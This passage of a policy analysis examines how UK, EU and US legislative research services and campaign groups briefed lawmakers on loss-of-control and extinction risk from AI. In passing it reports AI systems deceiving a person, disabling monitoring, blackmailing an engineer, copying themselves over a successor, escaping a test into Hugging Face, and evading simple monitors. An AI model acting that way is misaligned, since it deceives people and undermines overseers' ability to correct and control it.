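Members and their staff can also ask a chatbot. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models the survey's general question. Their median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle nine-tenths of the human researchers' answers had ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk thinks the models largely repeat what people have written, including published surveys. An aide who consulted several of them would wrongly conclude that there is a consensus.

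### The case against numbers

The first complaint about these figures is that they are unstable. Extinction through loss of control cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general, because it is only one of the ways those advances might cause extinction. Yet researchers asked about loss of control gave a median twice as high. Naming a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. The choice of average also matters, since the general question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and an analyst could accurately report either. Grace and colleagues cite a far more extreme case, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included example odds of other rare events.

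AI researchers also have no special record as forecasters. Superforecasters, people who have predicted world events unusually well in past tournaments, have estimated AI risk at about a tenth of the level specialists have. Either group might be right, but an analyst who prints only one group's figure has picked a side. The survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety research, which complicates choosing the specialists' figure.

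Critics also say that worried people are more likely to answer. Self-selection can badly distort results. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a version of the general question, the median answer fell in the 40–60% band, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The audience had chosen to attend, so its answers don't represent any wider group.

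Grace's survey is less vulnerable to this charge. In the October 2025 *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which runs the survey, Katja Grace explained that the invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Researchers who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. Grace is defending her own work, and nobody knows how the 85% who did not respond would have answered. Still, the best available reply to the charge is that people who have barely considered the subject are unlikely to have joined a survey to raise the alarm about it.

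The more serious objection is that the estimates are unstable. That is a reason not to treat 5% as the probability of extinction, but a much weaker reason not to report what researchers think. "Some experts argue" relies on the same unstable opinions and hides their instability. The phrase would be the same whether the median estimate were 0.5% or 50%.

### Two ways to rewrite the sentence

An analyst with room for one more line could replace "some experts argue that loss of control could present an existential risk" with the survey:

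In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Their median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, and individual estimates ranged from 0% to 100%. Of the researchers invited, 15% responded.

Members would learn that the concern extends well beyond a few campaigners, and that the researchers disagree enormously. They could also look up the source. But someone might quote "5%" in a debate and drop everything else, as Lord Fairfax dropped Sir Ken McCallum's caveats. The figure would also be ageing, because the researchers gave their answers in October 2023. And members still wouldn't know why anyone expects the danger.

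The other option is to leave out the numbers and give the reasons:

"Researchers disagree about whether future AI could permanently escape human control. Those who fear it point to laboratory tests in which models disabled simulated oversight, while those who doubt it expect monitoring to catch such behaviour in time. Nobody has a reliable way to calculate the odds."

A member could take this sentence into a committee hearing and ask a witness how good the monitoring is, a question no percentage would prompt. It would also stay accurate if the polls changed, though not if the evidence did. But a reader may assume the two camps are equal in size, and some members will take the last clause, "nobody can calculate the odds," as permission to treat the odds as zero. A two-page briefing has room for both sentences, and each gives information the other omits.

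## Do legislators use these briefings, and who else informs them?

Researchers have asked British MPs what they read, but mostly before the warnings that AI could cause human extinction. The best evidence of what informs members on that subject is what they said in debates and whom they thanked.

### What MPs say they read

*The Role of Research in the UK Parliament* (Kenny, Rose and colleagues, 2017) drew on surveys and interviews with 157 MPs, peers, members' staff and officials. Of the 23 MPs who reported which sources of research they used most regularly, 87% chose "specific organisations", which ranged from the Institute for Fiscal Studies to CAMRA, a group that campaigns for real ale. The House of Commons Library came second with 78%. Only five chose POST, and one Lords committee official knew "virtually nothing" about it.

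MPs who used the Library trusted it almost completely. One tried to read through the Library's note before speaking in any debate, because the whole House accepted it as "beyond dispute". Another said he and his colleagues assumed anything from the Library was true. That trust is well placed for unemployment figures, but it also means members can give a vague sentence about extinction as much weight as a statistic.

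Eleven of the 18 MPs who answered a question about how they get research said that most of what they used arrived unsolicited, whereas most staff and officials went looking for it. One MP recalled that the Trades Union Congress had sent a summary of the clauses it cared about within about 48 hours of a bill's announcement. A peer praised charities for understanding when their material would be useful. An organisation that writes to MPs at the right moment therefore has an advantage over an office that publishes a better paper on its website.

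MPs also favour numbers. Eleven of 12 MPs named statistics among the types of research they used most often, and only three named expert opinion. At a 2016 workshop run by the political scientist Marc Geddes and colleagues, a parliamentary librarian said that members were happy with a number because it looked more verifiable. Kenny and colleagues also found that some people used research to support views they already held. Nine people, none of them an MP or a peer, said they used research for balance.

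The samples are small, and people may make their own reading habits sound better than they are. The team could not survey peers, though it interviewed 16. Some of the researchers worked at POST, which had an interest in the results, but the finding that so few MPs used POST did not make it look good.

In *How researchers in UK Parliament engage with academic research*, Maisuria (2025) surveyed 47 people in the unit that writes the briefings, which includes the Commons Library and POST, and interviewed 19. Participants found academic papers slow to appear, hard to read quickly and often behind paywalls, while think tanks and similar bodies produced usable material in time for parliamentary business. Some researchers avoided academics whose politics they could not judge. Others paired opposing views, which Maisuria warned could give a marginal position the same weight as an established one.

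Some of the organisations that write to members are also sources for the researchers who brief them. In January 2026 the House of Lords Library, which Maisuria's study did not cover, told peers about ControlAI's recommendations, citing the campaign group's own statement.

### Requests and citations in Congress

CRS told a House hearing in June 2026 that it had produced about 75,000 custom responses to congressional offices, according to an automated summary by the website Citizen Portal. If that is a yearly figure, it comes to about 140 for each senator and representative. Congress plainly uses CRS, but the total does not show how many requests concerned AI or whether the answers changed anyone's mind.

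CRS's director, Karen Donfried, advised members at the hearing to "go to CRS first", according to the Committee on House Administration's *Top takeaways from full committee hearing on the Congressional Research Service*. She was answering a question about constituents, and her example was helping staff find available grants. An office could use CRS every week for that kind of help without asking about loss of control of AI.

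Members and their staff can also use AI systems, which are quicker than briefings. FedScoop reported that one congressman asked an AI system during a hearing whether AI should replace CRS, and it answered "probably not". A representative said that "most staff" use AI, after a summary of one of her amendments went to a committee with the words "Claude responded" still in it. Staff who ask a chatbot about extinction will probably get answers within the narrow range that Kauk found.

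Counting citations in speeches misses much of a research service's influence. The Congressional Research Service's memoranda, consultations and replies to individual inquiries need not appear in the public record. Briefings also attribute claims to their sources, so a member who learns from one that the head of MI5 has warned about autonomous AI will naturally quote the head of MI5 rather than the briefing.

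A briefing's influence can also depend on who holds power. *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem*, a First Branch Forecast newsletter article, describes how House leaders took over some of the work of legislating from committees from the 1980s onwards, which made independent analysts' work harder. Even an excellent paper written for a committee's staff has less influence if the committee no longer makes the decisions.

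### Westminster Hall, 10 December 2025

Two British debates, four weeks apart, are a useful test of whether legislators use these briefings, because members in both had a Library paper written for the occasion. The Commons Library published *Debate on AI safety* on 9 December 2025. The next afternoon Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened a 90-minute debate on the subject in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber.

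According to the record on Parallel Parliament (2025), Mohamed thanked two members of PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI, and an author whose book is called *Driven to Extinction*. He encouraged all MPs to read the briefing PauseAI had sent them. He cited the Commons Library once, for the share of British electricity that data centres use (2.5%, with a fourfold rise expected by 2030). Nobody else mentioned the Library.

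Mohamed relied on scientists for his account of the danger itself, quoting Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and then reading out the 2023 extinction statement. He also described an AI system that had lied to a person by claiming to be visually impaired, but did not explain that this happened in a test. It was a safety test of GPT-4, and the testers had prompted the model along the way.

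Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, cited tests by Apollo Research that had found an OpenAI model trying to deceive users and disable monitoring. Sarah Russell of Labour noticed people from ControlAI in the public gallery. She worried about companies putting systems they do not fully understand into military hardware, and said nobody had to be a "catastrophist" to share the worry. Most of the other speakers, who had about three minutes each, talked about chatbots, deepfakes, scams, jobs or copyright. Kanishka Narayan, replying for the government, described the AI Security Institute's tests for cyber and biological dangers but did not respond to the claims about extinction.

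### Grand Committee, 8 January 2026

Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened the Lords debate by thanking ControlAI, which he called "a company working in this area", for its support in preparing his speech (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He then asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban. Peers could learn from the Library's briefing, but not from his speech, that ControlAI was a campaign group whose central demand was a ban.

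Only one speaker mentioned the briefing. Viscount Camrose, for the Conservatives, thanked the Library for its "very helpful notes" and said they had needed to include a definition of artificial general intelligence. The published briefing defines superintelligent AI but not artificial general intelligence, so Camrose apparently mixed up the two terms while arguing that governments, companies and researchers use them inconsistently.

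The table traces the main claims about catastrophe in both debates to the source that the speaker gave.

| Claim | Speaker | Source given |
|---|---|---|
| People are "basically cooked" if they must compete with smarter, misaligned AI | Mohamed, December | Yoshua Bengio |
| The existential risk is above 50% | Mohamed, December | Geoffrey Hinton |
| A model tried to disable monitoring | Lake, December | Apollo Research |
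| AI may evade human control | Fairfax, January | The head of MI5 |
| There is a 10% to 25% chance of AI destroying humanity | Fairfax, January | Anthropic's chief executive |
| AI that improves itself could be the point at which humans lose control | Baroness Ritchie, January | Anthropic's chief scientist, in *The Guardian* |
| No technical solution is in sight | Baroness Ritchie, January | ControlAI |
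| An AI system tried to blackmail an engineer | Lord Goldsmith, January | An Anthropic experiment |

No speaker credited a research service with any of these. The MI5 warning appears in the Library's briefing, but Fairfax had already included it in his question. Goldsmith's blackmail story resembles a passage in the briefing, but he probably got it from somewhere else. The Library described models blackmailing "officials" in a hypothetical company, while Goldsmith's story involved an engineer, as did an earlier test that Anthropic had published.

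Fairfax quoted both percentages in Parliament without important context. Hinton has said that he personally puts the risk above 50%, but his usual public estimate is 10% to 20% because he allows for colleagues who think it is lower. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave 10% to 25% as the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, including through misuse and conflict between states. Fairfax spoke of AI destroying humanity, which is narrower and more extreme. If a research service had published these figures with their definitions, other peers could have used them to challenge him.

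Nobody used the Library's most useful finding for a sceptic either, which was that experts agreed AI systems could not currently undermine human control. Neither the minister nor Baroness Bennett, who said she began from "some scepticism" about human-level AI, mentioned it. Nor did anyone use the Library's distinction between passive and active loss of control. Baroness Kidron came close when she warned that AI will evade control because people have designed systems in which "no one can intervene in time", but she has worked on technology regulation for years and may well have reached that view without the Library's help.

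No speaker in either debate named the International AI Safety Report, although speakers in both quoted Bengio, its chair. Mohamed instead quoted Bengio's remark that people might be "cooked", an understandable choice for a three-minute speech. A research service's usual wording is hard to quote because the service takes no position, so members who want to argue for something must look elsewhere for supporting quotations.

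### What campaign groups offer

On 29 January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the government about an international moratorium on superintelligent AI and began by thanking ControlAI, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). It was the third debate in about seven weeks in which the opening speaker thanked a campaign group for its help.

An adviser to ControlAI wrote in May 2025 that she had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians in Britain and that few of them knew much about AI risk. On 9 December, the day before the Westminster Hall debate, more than 100 lawmakers were backing ControlAI's call for legislation on the most powerful systems (Hersey, 2025, *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation*).

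Campaigners will meet a member in person and supply a reason to act, a quotation from someone famous and a specific request to put to a minister. Most of the quotations are genuine and easy to check, but campaigners have no reason to include experts who disagree or to mention the conditions attached to a prediction. Relying on ControlAI's briefings, Ritchie told peers that no technical solution was in sight. The Library had described two teams at the AI Security Institute working on the problem, their methods, and the difficulty of making those methods work without constant human supervision. The problem is unsolved in both accounts, but a peer who had read the Library's could ask the minister a much better question.

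The record is not enough to establish that ControlAI persuaded these members. Fairfax said he had worried about the subject since reading a book in his twenties, decades before ControlAI existed, and a campaign group tends to approach people who are likely to agree. Campaigners may have supplied the speeches for members who already held these views.

By June 2026 the list of authorities had grown. Westminster Brief's *AI Regulation Bill* records another Lords debate, in which a peer named the Pope, the Archbishop of Canterbury, the head of MI5, Anthropic's founders and military chiefs as calling for action.

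### Committees that weigh the evidence themselves

Select committees work differently because members question the people making the claims. On 17 December 2025, for the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), MPs and peers heard Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, alongside Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work. A committee can ask Yampolskiy how he reached his figure, which readers can't do when a briefing says only that "some experts argue" something.

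The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee took this furthest in *Large language models and generative AI*, published in February 2024. The committee heard 41 witnesses and reviewed more than 900 pages of written evidence. Unlike any of the four research services, it separated catastrophic risk from existential risk and gave each a time frame and a judgement of likelihood.

The committee expected AI mainly to worsen existing near-term threats, such as cyberattacks, terrorism and synthetic images of child abuse, within three years. It defined a catastrophe as causing thousands of deaths in the UK and tens of billions of pounds in damage. It thought this unlikely within three years but would not rule it out, and noted that nobody had warning indicators for a rapid escalation in AI's capabilities. It concluded that existential risks were "almost certain" not to materialise within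 three years and "highly likely" not to within a decade.

Members can argue with statements like these because they are clear about what the committee feared and by when, and anyone can check the three-year judgements after February 2027. But on the UK probability yardstick, saying it is "highly likely" that existential risks will not emerge within the decade would leave at least a 10% chance that they will. The committee presumably meant a smaller chance, since it hoped that concern about such risks would decline and urged ministers not to let them distract from opportunities and immediate harms.

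The Lords committee based its judgements on testimony from 2023, before the developers' 2025 tests on biological weapons. Some witnesses were companies with products to sell, and the committee itself warned ministers that large technology firms could capture regulators. Still, peers who disagreed with one another endorsed a set of dated estimates. POST, the Lords Library and the Commons Library all had access to those estimates and could have remained impartial by reporting them without making their own.

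### Forums, a commissioned report and lobbyists

US senators also sought out experts directly. Between September and December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and three colleagues held nine "AI Insight Forums" for senators, with more than 150 invited guests. The press could not attend. Guests at the first forum included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, and senators there had to submit their questions in writing. The eighth forum, on 6 December, was about risk, alignment and "doomsday scenarios". Participants included Bengio and Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who has long dismissed fears of extinction. Only the participants' written statements are public, so outsiders cannot tell which arguments impressed the senators.

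After nine forums, the four organisers published a roadmap for AI policy in May 2024. They noted that experts disagreed about what artificial general intelligence was, and asked Senate committees to define it and assess its likelihood and the size of the risk. A research service might have supplied this kind of analysis.

The Gladstone report was far more definite. In late 2022 the State Department hired Gladstone AI, a four-person company that had briefed officials on AI, to study the security risks of advanced AI. Its staff spoke to more than 200 people in government, AI companies and research. Their report, made public in March 2024, focused on weaponisation and loss of control and warned of a possible "extinction-level threat". They recommended that Congress make it illegal to train models with more than a certain amount of computing power without a licence.

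Because the government had paid for the study, some news coverage made it sound like an official finding, but the State Department said it did not represent the government's views. Much of the company's evidence was hard to check because it came from anonymous employees of AI laboratories. Some of them gave informal estimates, ranging from 4% to 20%, of the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. Gladstone warned that these figures were probably biased. No such incident happened. That does not prove a 4% estimate wrong, but people who repeatedly estimate 20% for a single year deserve less trust if nothing happens.

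Gladstone's staff could recommend a criminal law, which CRS forbids its own staff to do. Gladstone could also treat interviews with insiders as a warning worth acting on, which GAO's evidence standard would make difficult. In 2024, legislators could find a firm conclusion about extinction in the Gladstone report, but not in anything their own research services had published.

AI companies have also been briefing legislators, and much of this leaves little public record. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to about $1.8 million in 2024. Disclosure forms show the amounts and the bills lobbied on, but not what the lobbyists claimed. In a 2022 document sent to EU officials, which *Time* later obtained, OpenAI maintained that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system but acknowledged that people could use it for high-risk purposes. Eight months later Altman, its chief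 executive, signed the extinction statement. He could consistently believe that GPT-3 was harmless and that a later model might not be, but a legislator needs to see both documents to ask him about it.

Legislators can also overstate what lobbying achieves. Shockat Adam, an independent MP, said in the December debate that "intense lobbying killed" SB 1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic harm. Companies lobbied hard against the bill, but the legislature passed it and the governor vetoed it. People outside the governor's office cannot say how much the lobbying influenced his decision.

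### Did members of Congress go further than CRS?

Members of Congress were discussing existential risk before CRS mentioned it in a general report on AI, though they did not always recognise it. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Richard Blumenthal read Altman an old remark of his, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, when he had meant extinction. A paragraph from CRS explaining such warnings could have prevented the misunderstanding.

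By 2024 members of Congress were openly arguing about catastrophic AI risk. In April, Mitt Romney and three other senators from both parties proposed federal oversight of the most advanced models to prevent extreme risks, meaning biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear attacks. In August Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, opposed the Californian bill partly because she thought it was skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks" at the expense of demonstrable ones such as misinformation. CRS's general reports gave no full account of this dispute, though in 2023 CRS had quoted the warning about biological weapons, one of the risks that concerned Romney's group.

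In September 2025 Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill to make companies submit advanced AI systems for government testing before release. The bill's definition of loss of control includes a system that subverts human oversight or efforts to shut it down. CRS's main report on AI regulation, published three months earlier, had one sentence on alignment.

These dates show that some members were ahead of CRS's published work. They do not show what influenced those members, or that CRS had failed them, because its analysts may have answered their questions privately. Two months after misreading Altman, Blumenthal chaired a hearing at which Bengio, Russell and Amodei testified about the dangers. He may have learned what the warnings meant from that testimony, or equally from his staff, a lobbyist, the forums or a confidential CRS memorandum. The public record would look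 the same in each case.

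## Did the services ask for too much evidence, or too little?

By December 2026 some of these briefings were several years old, so readers can compare them with what happened next. The table has one dated sentence from each of the four services and one from the House of Lords Library.

| Sentence, shortened | Office and year | When written | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating robots are "a speculated and unlikely future", centuries away | EPRS, 2019 | Misleading about what worried people believed | Still misleading |
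| Most analysts think general AI "unlikely to occur for a decade or longer" | CRS, 2021 | Probably accurate, but unsourced | Out of date on CRS's own definition |
| Experts have "varying opinions" on general AI and superintelligence | POST, 2023 | Accurate | Accurate |
| "Definitive statements" about the risks are difficult to make | GAO, 2025 | Accurate | Accurate, though GAO had begun its own tests |
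| AI systems are "currently not capable of undermining human control" | Lords Library, 2026 | Accurate on a strict definition | Out of date |

Only the EPRS sentence was wrong when it was written, because it responded to an argument that appears in none of the essays Boucher had published the year before.

The CRS sentence is harder to judge. Harris was reporting what "most analysts" believed, and in 2021 most of them probably did. Whether the forecast was accurate depends on the definition of general AI. Harris defined it as systems that show intelligent behaviour "across a range of cognitive tasks". By April 2025 CRS was describing language models that could do arithmetic and write programs, tasks outside their original training, and that had surpassed people on traditional English-language tests. Those models seem to meet Harris's definition, only four years after the forecast. The January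 2025 International AI Safety Report used a stricter definition, in which general AI equals or beats people at almost every cognitive task. Under that definition, the forecast is still open until 2031.

Harris's next sentence has held up better. It said that some researchers thought refining existing tools would be enough to produce general AI, while others thought it would take a new breakthrough. This gave members a reason to watch how fast the existing tools were improving. A year earlier, Boucher had given MEPs only the view that a breakthrough was needed.

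POST's sentence has lasted because almost nothing could contradict it. Experts disagreed about general AI long before 2023 and will probably still disagree in 2030. GAO's sentence is similarly hard to contradict, because few statements about a new technology are ever definitive. GAO did not apply that standard to the benefits. Although it called them as unclear as the risks, the same summary opens by stating that generative AI "could revolutionize entire industries" and may soon raise productivity dramatically. GAO could have written an equally tentative sentence about loss of control and cited the laboratory tests.

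### "Experts agree"

For the debate of 8 January 2026, the House of Lords Library told peers that "Experts agree that AI systems are currently not capable of undermining human control." Its source was the International AI Safety Report. The report's second edition, published four weeks later, still supported this claim, so the Library had reported the best evidence correctly.

But the Library's wording was looser than its source, where "loss of control" means something close to irreversible. In ordinary English, an AI system "undermines" control even if it only disables a monitor for an afternoon. The Library's next sentence reported that some systems had begun to show "rudimentary versions" of such abilities, so a careful reader could have seen that "not capable" was too strong.

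In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test and broke into Hugging Face. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister about it on 4 September. In the committee's published letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what the incident meant for the UK's safety framework and whether the rules on reporting such incidents were adequate. She also asked how confident ministers were in companies' testing before release, and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. She treated the escape as an established fact, which would have been hard to imagine in a parliamentary letter a year earlier.

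The escape happened during a test and fell far short of the strict definition of loss of control, a system that nobody can stop. However, in December 2026 the AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the most capable models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning, and that recent models more often get past simple monitoring in simulated tests.

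The Library had made no mistake in January, but a peer who repeated its sentence that autumn would have misled the House. Adding "as of October 2025", the date of the sentence's newest source, would have reduced that risk. The Library had also quoted the institute's finding that some of the abilities needed to evade control "are improving", and that statement needed no correction.

### What the offices revised

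POST does not normally revise its briefings, and the Lords Library wrote its paper for a single debate. The Commons Library reported the escape to MPs in a new document, its introduction of October 2026.

The Congressional Research Service's revisions show which new evidence it thought worth adding. Harris's In Focus on generative AI reached its fifth version in less than two years. The "hidden capabilities" in the first version became "emergent abilities" in the fifth. Harris added a judge's decision to throw out expert testimony because it contained false information from an AI system. A new paragraph covers "safety and security risks", with examples of people tricking models into breaking their rules or leaking data, and of a Chinese company storing Americans' data abroad. Harris also added a sharper question to the 2023 one about independent testing, asking whether companies' assessments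 of themselves were adequate. The additions mostly concern problems that had already occurred, and the fifth version still does not mention loss of control or catastrophe.

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) hedged its warnings about AI and biological weapons more as the evidence for them grew stronger. In August 2023, Harris repeated Matheny's warning without a hedge. Developers' tests in 2025 gave the warning more support, because they could not rule out that AI would help novices make such weapons. Yet in July 2026, CRS's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* stated that "some researchers argue" that people could misuse AI in this way, and that biological designs produced by AI "may not be viable".

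The later text is still the better briefing. CRS explained that it was cautious because a design is only a prediction until someone physically makes and tests it. It also quoted Jennifer Doudna, a Nobel prize-winning chemist, who said in June 2026 that she was not seeing chatbots come up with brand-new ideas. But both points are about new designs, whereas the developers had worried about help for novices, who do not need a brand-new idea to make a known pathogen.

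Loss of control also appears in this paper on biology. CRS listed it among the risks named in a framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 and in a policy proposal that Anthropic released in June. CRS did not explain the term, so members learned that two leading developers list loss of control alongside biological weapons, but not why.

Most of the unsourced sentences in these comparisons are reassuring, such as Harris's "decade or longer" and Boucher's "centuries". Analysts usually included a warning only after it had appeared in a Senate hearing or a bill, or had come from the head of MI5. On loss of control, then, the services asked for too much evidence for warnings and too little for reassurances. The Lords Library was an exception, because its reassurance had good footnotes. A handful of sentences cannot prove a general bias, and CRS's unhedged biological warning of 2023 is a counterexample.

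### The argument over waiting

Legislators face a similar choice when they decide whether to regulate. The 2025 International AI Safety Report called this choice an "evidence dilemma". Measures based on thin evidence may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if governments wait for stronger evidence, a sudden jump in what AI can do may leave society unprepared or make the damage impossible to prevent.

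In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue against waiting for more evidence. They think evidence is indispensable, but argue that the evidence lawmakers receive is skewed, so lawmakers who demand a lot of it will keep neglecting the same risks. Companies disclose what suits them. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users. Companies may also avoid putting their concerns in writing. Casper and colleagues quote a legal guide warning that an engineer's email about a possible design fault can later help an opposing lawyer. If they are right, GAO's complaint that developers withhold technical information is a reason to require disclosure, because waiting will not produce the information.

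Their other argument is about unprecedented harm. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and that record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. A long run without disaster is weak evidence about a failure that happens only once. This matters especially for loss of control, because nobody can safely test whether it would happen.

One objection is that the same reasoning would justify preparing for any disaster someone can imagine, which gives legislators no way to choose between them. Casper and colleagues answer by distinguishing substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems (as a ban on a food ingredient does for food makers), from process rules, which govern how they go about it (as a requirement to print nutrition facts does). They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone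 a substantive rule, but they see it as a reason to pass a process rule at once, because registering models and reporting incidents will produce evidence about whichever danger turns out to be real.

Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues made the best-known case for a high standard in a 2024 essay, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks it addresses should meet "a high evidentiary standard". The essay called for research on marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds to what people could already do without it. It also proposed a blueprint that would match policies to conditions that might arise. This is a sensible answer to the evidence dilemma, because legislators could agree in advance what they would do if a certain danger appeared. A 2025 article in *Science* by a group of 20 (listed in the references of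 *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, 2025) took up the same theme, arguing that policy should draw on evidence and also help to produce it.

Casper and colleagues found these plans easy to agree with but "unworkably vague". Nobody could tell when researchers had done enough, so an opponent of regulation could keep asking for more. They also noted that five of the 17 essayists, including a vice president at Meta and the co-founders of several AI companies, had business ties that the essay did not disclose. In October 2024 the essayists added a note that some affiliations were missing, without listing them. Readers should know about a conflict of interest, even though it does not refute an argument. Onwurah's September letter raised a similar concern about Matt Clifford, who had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public body that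 funds research.

The comparison with tobacco is less convincing. Casper and colleagues print three unattributed quotations that call for more evidence and invite readers to guess who said what. One is from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a climate sceptic in 1990, and one from a 2024 letter by Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress about California's AI bill, SB 1047. The quotations sound alike, but by 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, so the doctor was disputing evidence that existed. Lofgren and her colleagues wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models, which was fair in August 2024. Within a year, developers' tests had made that claim a much weaker reason to wait.

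### Where the two sides agree

The two sides are closer in practice than their papers' titles suggest. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, who all co-wrote the *Science* article, to lead a working group on frontier models. The group's March 2025 draft recommended whistleblower protections, outside evaluations, public information about safety practices and a system for reporting harmful incidents. Casper and colleagues had included the same measures in a list of 15 published a month earlier.

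"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 policies that would help governments gather evidence about AI risks, and compares which governments had adopted them. In February 2025 the EU had adopted nine in full and five in part. The UK had adopted one, by setting up its AI Security Institute, and had no requirement to report AI incidents. Chi Onwurah asked about incident reporting in one of her questions in September 2026.

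The remaining disagreement is about the burden on developers. Casper and colleagues think it is light, because the largest developers had already promised to assess their own risks. GAO was more doubtful, noting in its April 2025 assessment that independent reviews might be "insufficient, costly, and time-consuming". Some companies also fear that their reports will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the reports persuaded legislators, and that persuading them is a proper use of evidence.

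A legislative research service can point out gaps in AI policy and raise options for lawmakers without estimating how likely a catastrophe is. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service warned that the president's voluntary scheme for examining new models might leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. It suggested that Congress might consider whether to require tests before release.

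### What a neutral office can mention

Telling members about a danger should require less evidence than regulating it, because a legislator who has never heard of loss of control cannot ask for the evidence that would show whether to worry about it.

Sceptics have two good reasons to keep even that bar fairly high. The first is that speculative claims take attention from people whom AI is already harming. In a two-page note, adding a paragraph on loss of control means cutting something else. But CRS, GAO and POST gave far more room to bias, jobs and false information than to catastrophe. A strict standard can also lead people to dismiss present harms. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at a Stanford centre, who dismissed concern about AI discrimination because there had not been "massive evidence" of it.

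The other reason is that an office that backs a contested forecast may lose the trust of members who reject it. CRS learned from its 2012 dispute over tax research how quickly members can turn against a study. The Office of Technology Assessment is a weaker example, since it closed in a round of budget cuts.

An analyst can report a forecast without endorsing it, however, and leaving it out is not neutral. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that members of the public submit to US regulators, uses an older distinction between two roles for experts. An issue advocate offers evidence that narrows the choice to a favoured policy, while an honest broker brings in diverse views and widens it. By that test, a service has a reason to include a serious minority view even if its analysts doubt it, because omitting the view leaves members with fewer options, whatever the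 analysts intend.

Reassurance can also damage trust. A member who relied on "a decade or longer" has reason to be annoyed. In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, the sceptics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called it meaningless to estimate the probability of disaster from general AI, because no past data exist to check the estimate against. If they are right, GAO was asking too much when it faulted agencies for leaving out likelihood, and Boucher had no basis for "unlikely".

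Much of the sceptical case is about timing. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* argues that AI companies are "not very close" to a system that could threaten humanity, and acknowledges that the industry mostly disagrees. But it also predicts that developers will eventually have to deal with the risk if they want to build general AI. A briefing could report both positions in two sentences, with a date, and members would see that the two sides disagree mainly about timing.

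### "Speculative and remote"

Staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee stated the trade-off openly in *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for a hearing on 27 May 2025. Its introduction describes the risks of frontier models as "for the moment, speculative and remote" and adds that the consequences "may be catastrophic or even existential". The staff asked legislators how they should weigh such risks, and did not answer for them. Committee staff have more freedom than CRS analysts, but that passage would not break CRS's rule against recommending legislation.

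The paper also weakens the claim that catastrophic risk crowds out present harm. Its first half covers automated systems that employers, hospitals and courts already use, including a sepsis-prediction tool that missed two-thirds of cases. The second half covers misuse and loss of control. The staff described a test in which a model due for replacement copied itself over its successor, and made clear that such behaviour had occurred in research settings. They explained that experts disagreed partly because the evidence was limited, though growing. They also quoted the evidence dilemma and printed a long extract from Newsom's veto of SB 1047, in which he wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that any state-level approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science".

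The word "remote" is a weak point because it can mean far off or improbable. The staff had just reported that many developers thought superhuman AI was imminent, which is hard to reconcile with the first meaning, and they gave no estimate to support the second. "Speculative" also fits poorly with their statement that researchers had found advanced AI could help people create biological and chemical weapons.

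One detail was out of date by the day of the hearing. The staff, relying on a 2023 policy document, reported that Anthropic's models appeared to be at level 2 on the company's risk scale, where level 3 means a substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse. On 22 May, five days before the hearing, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them.
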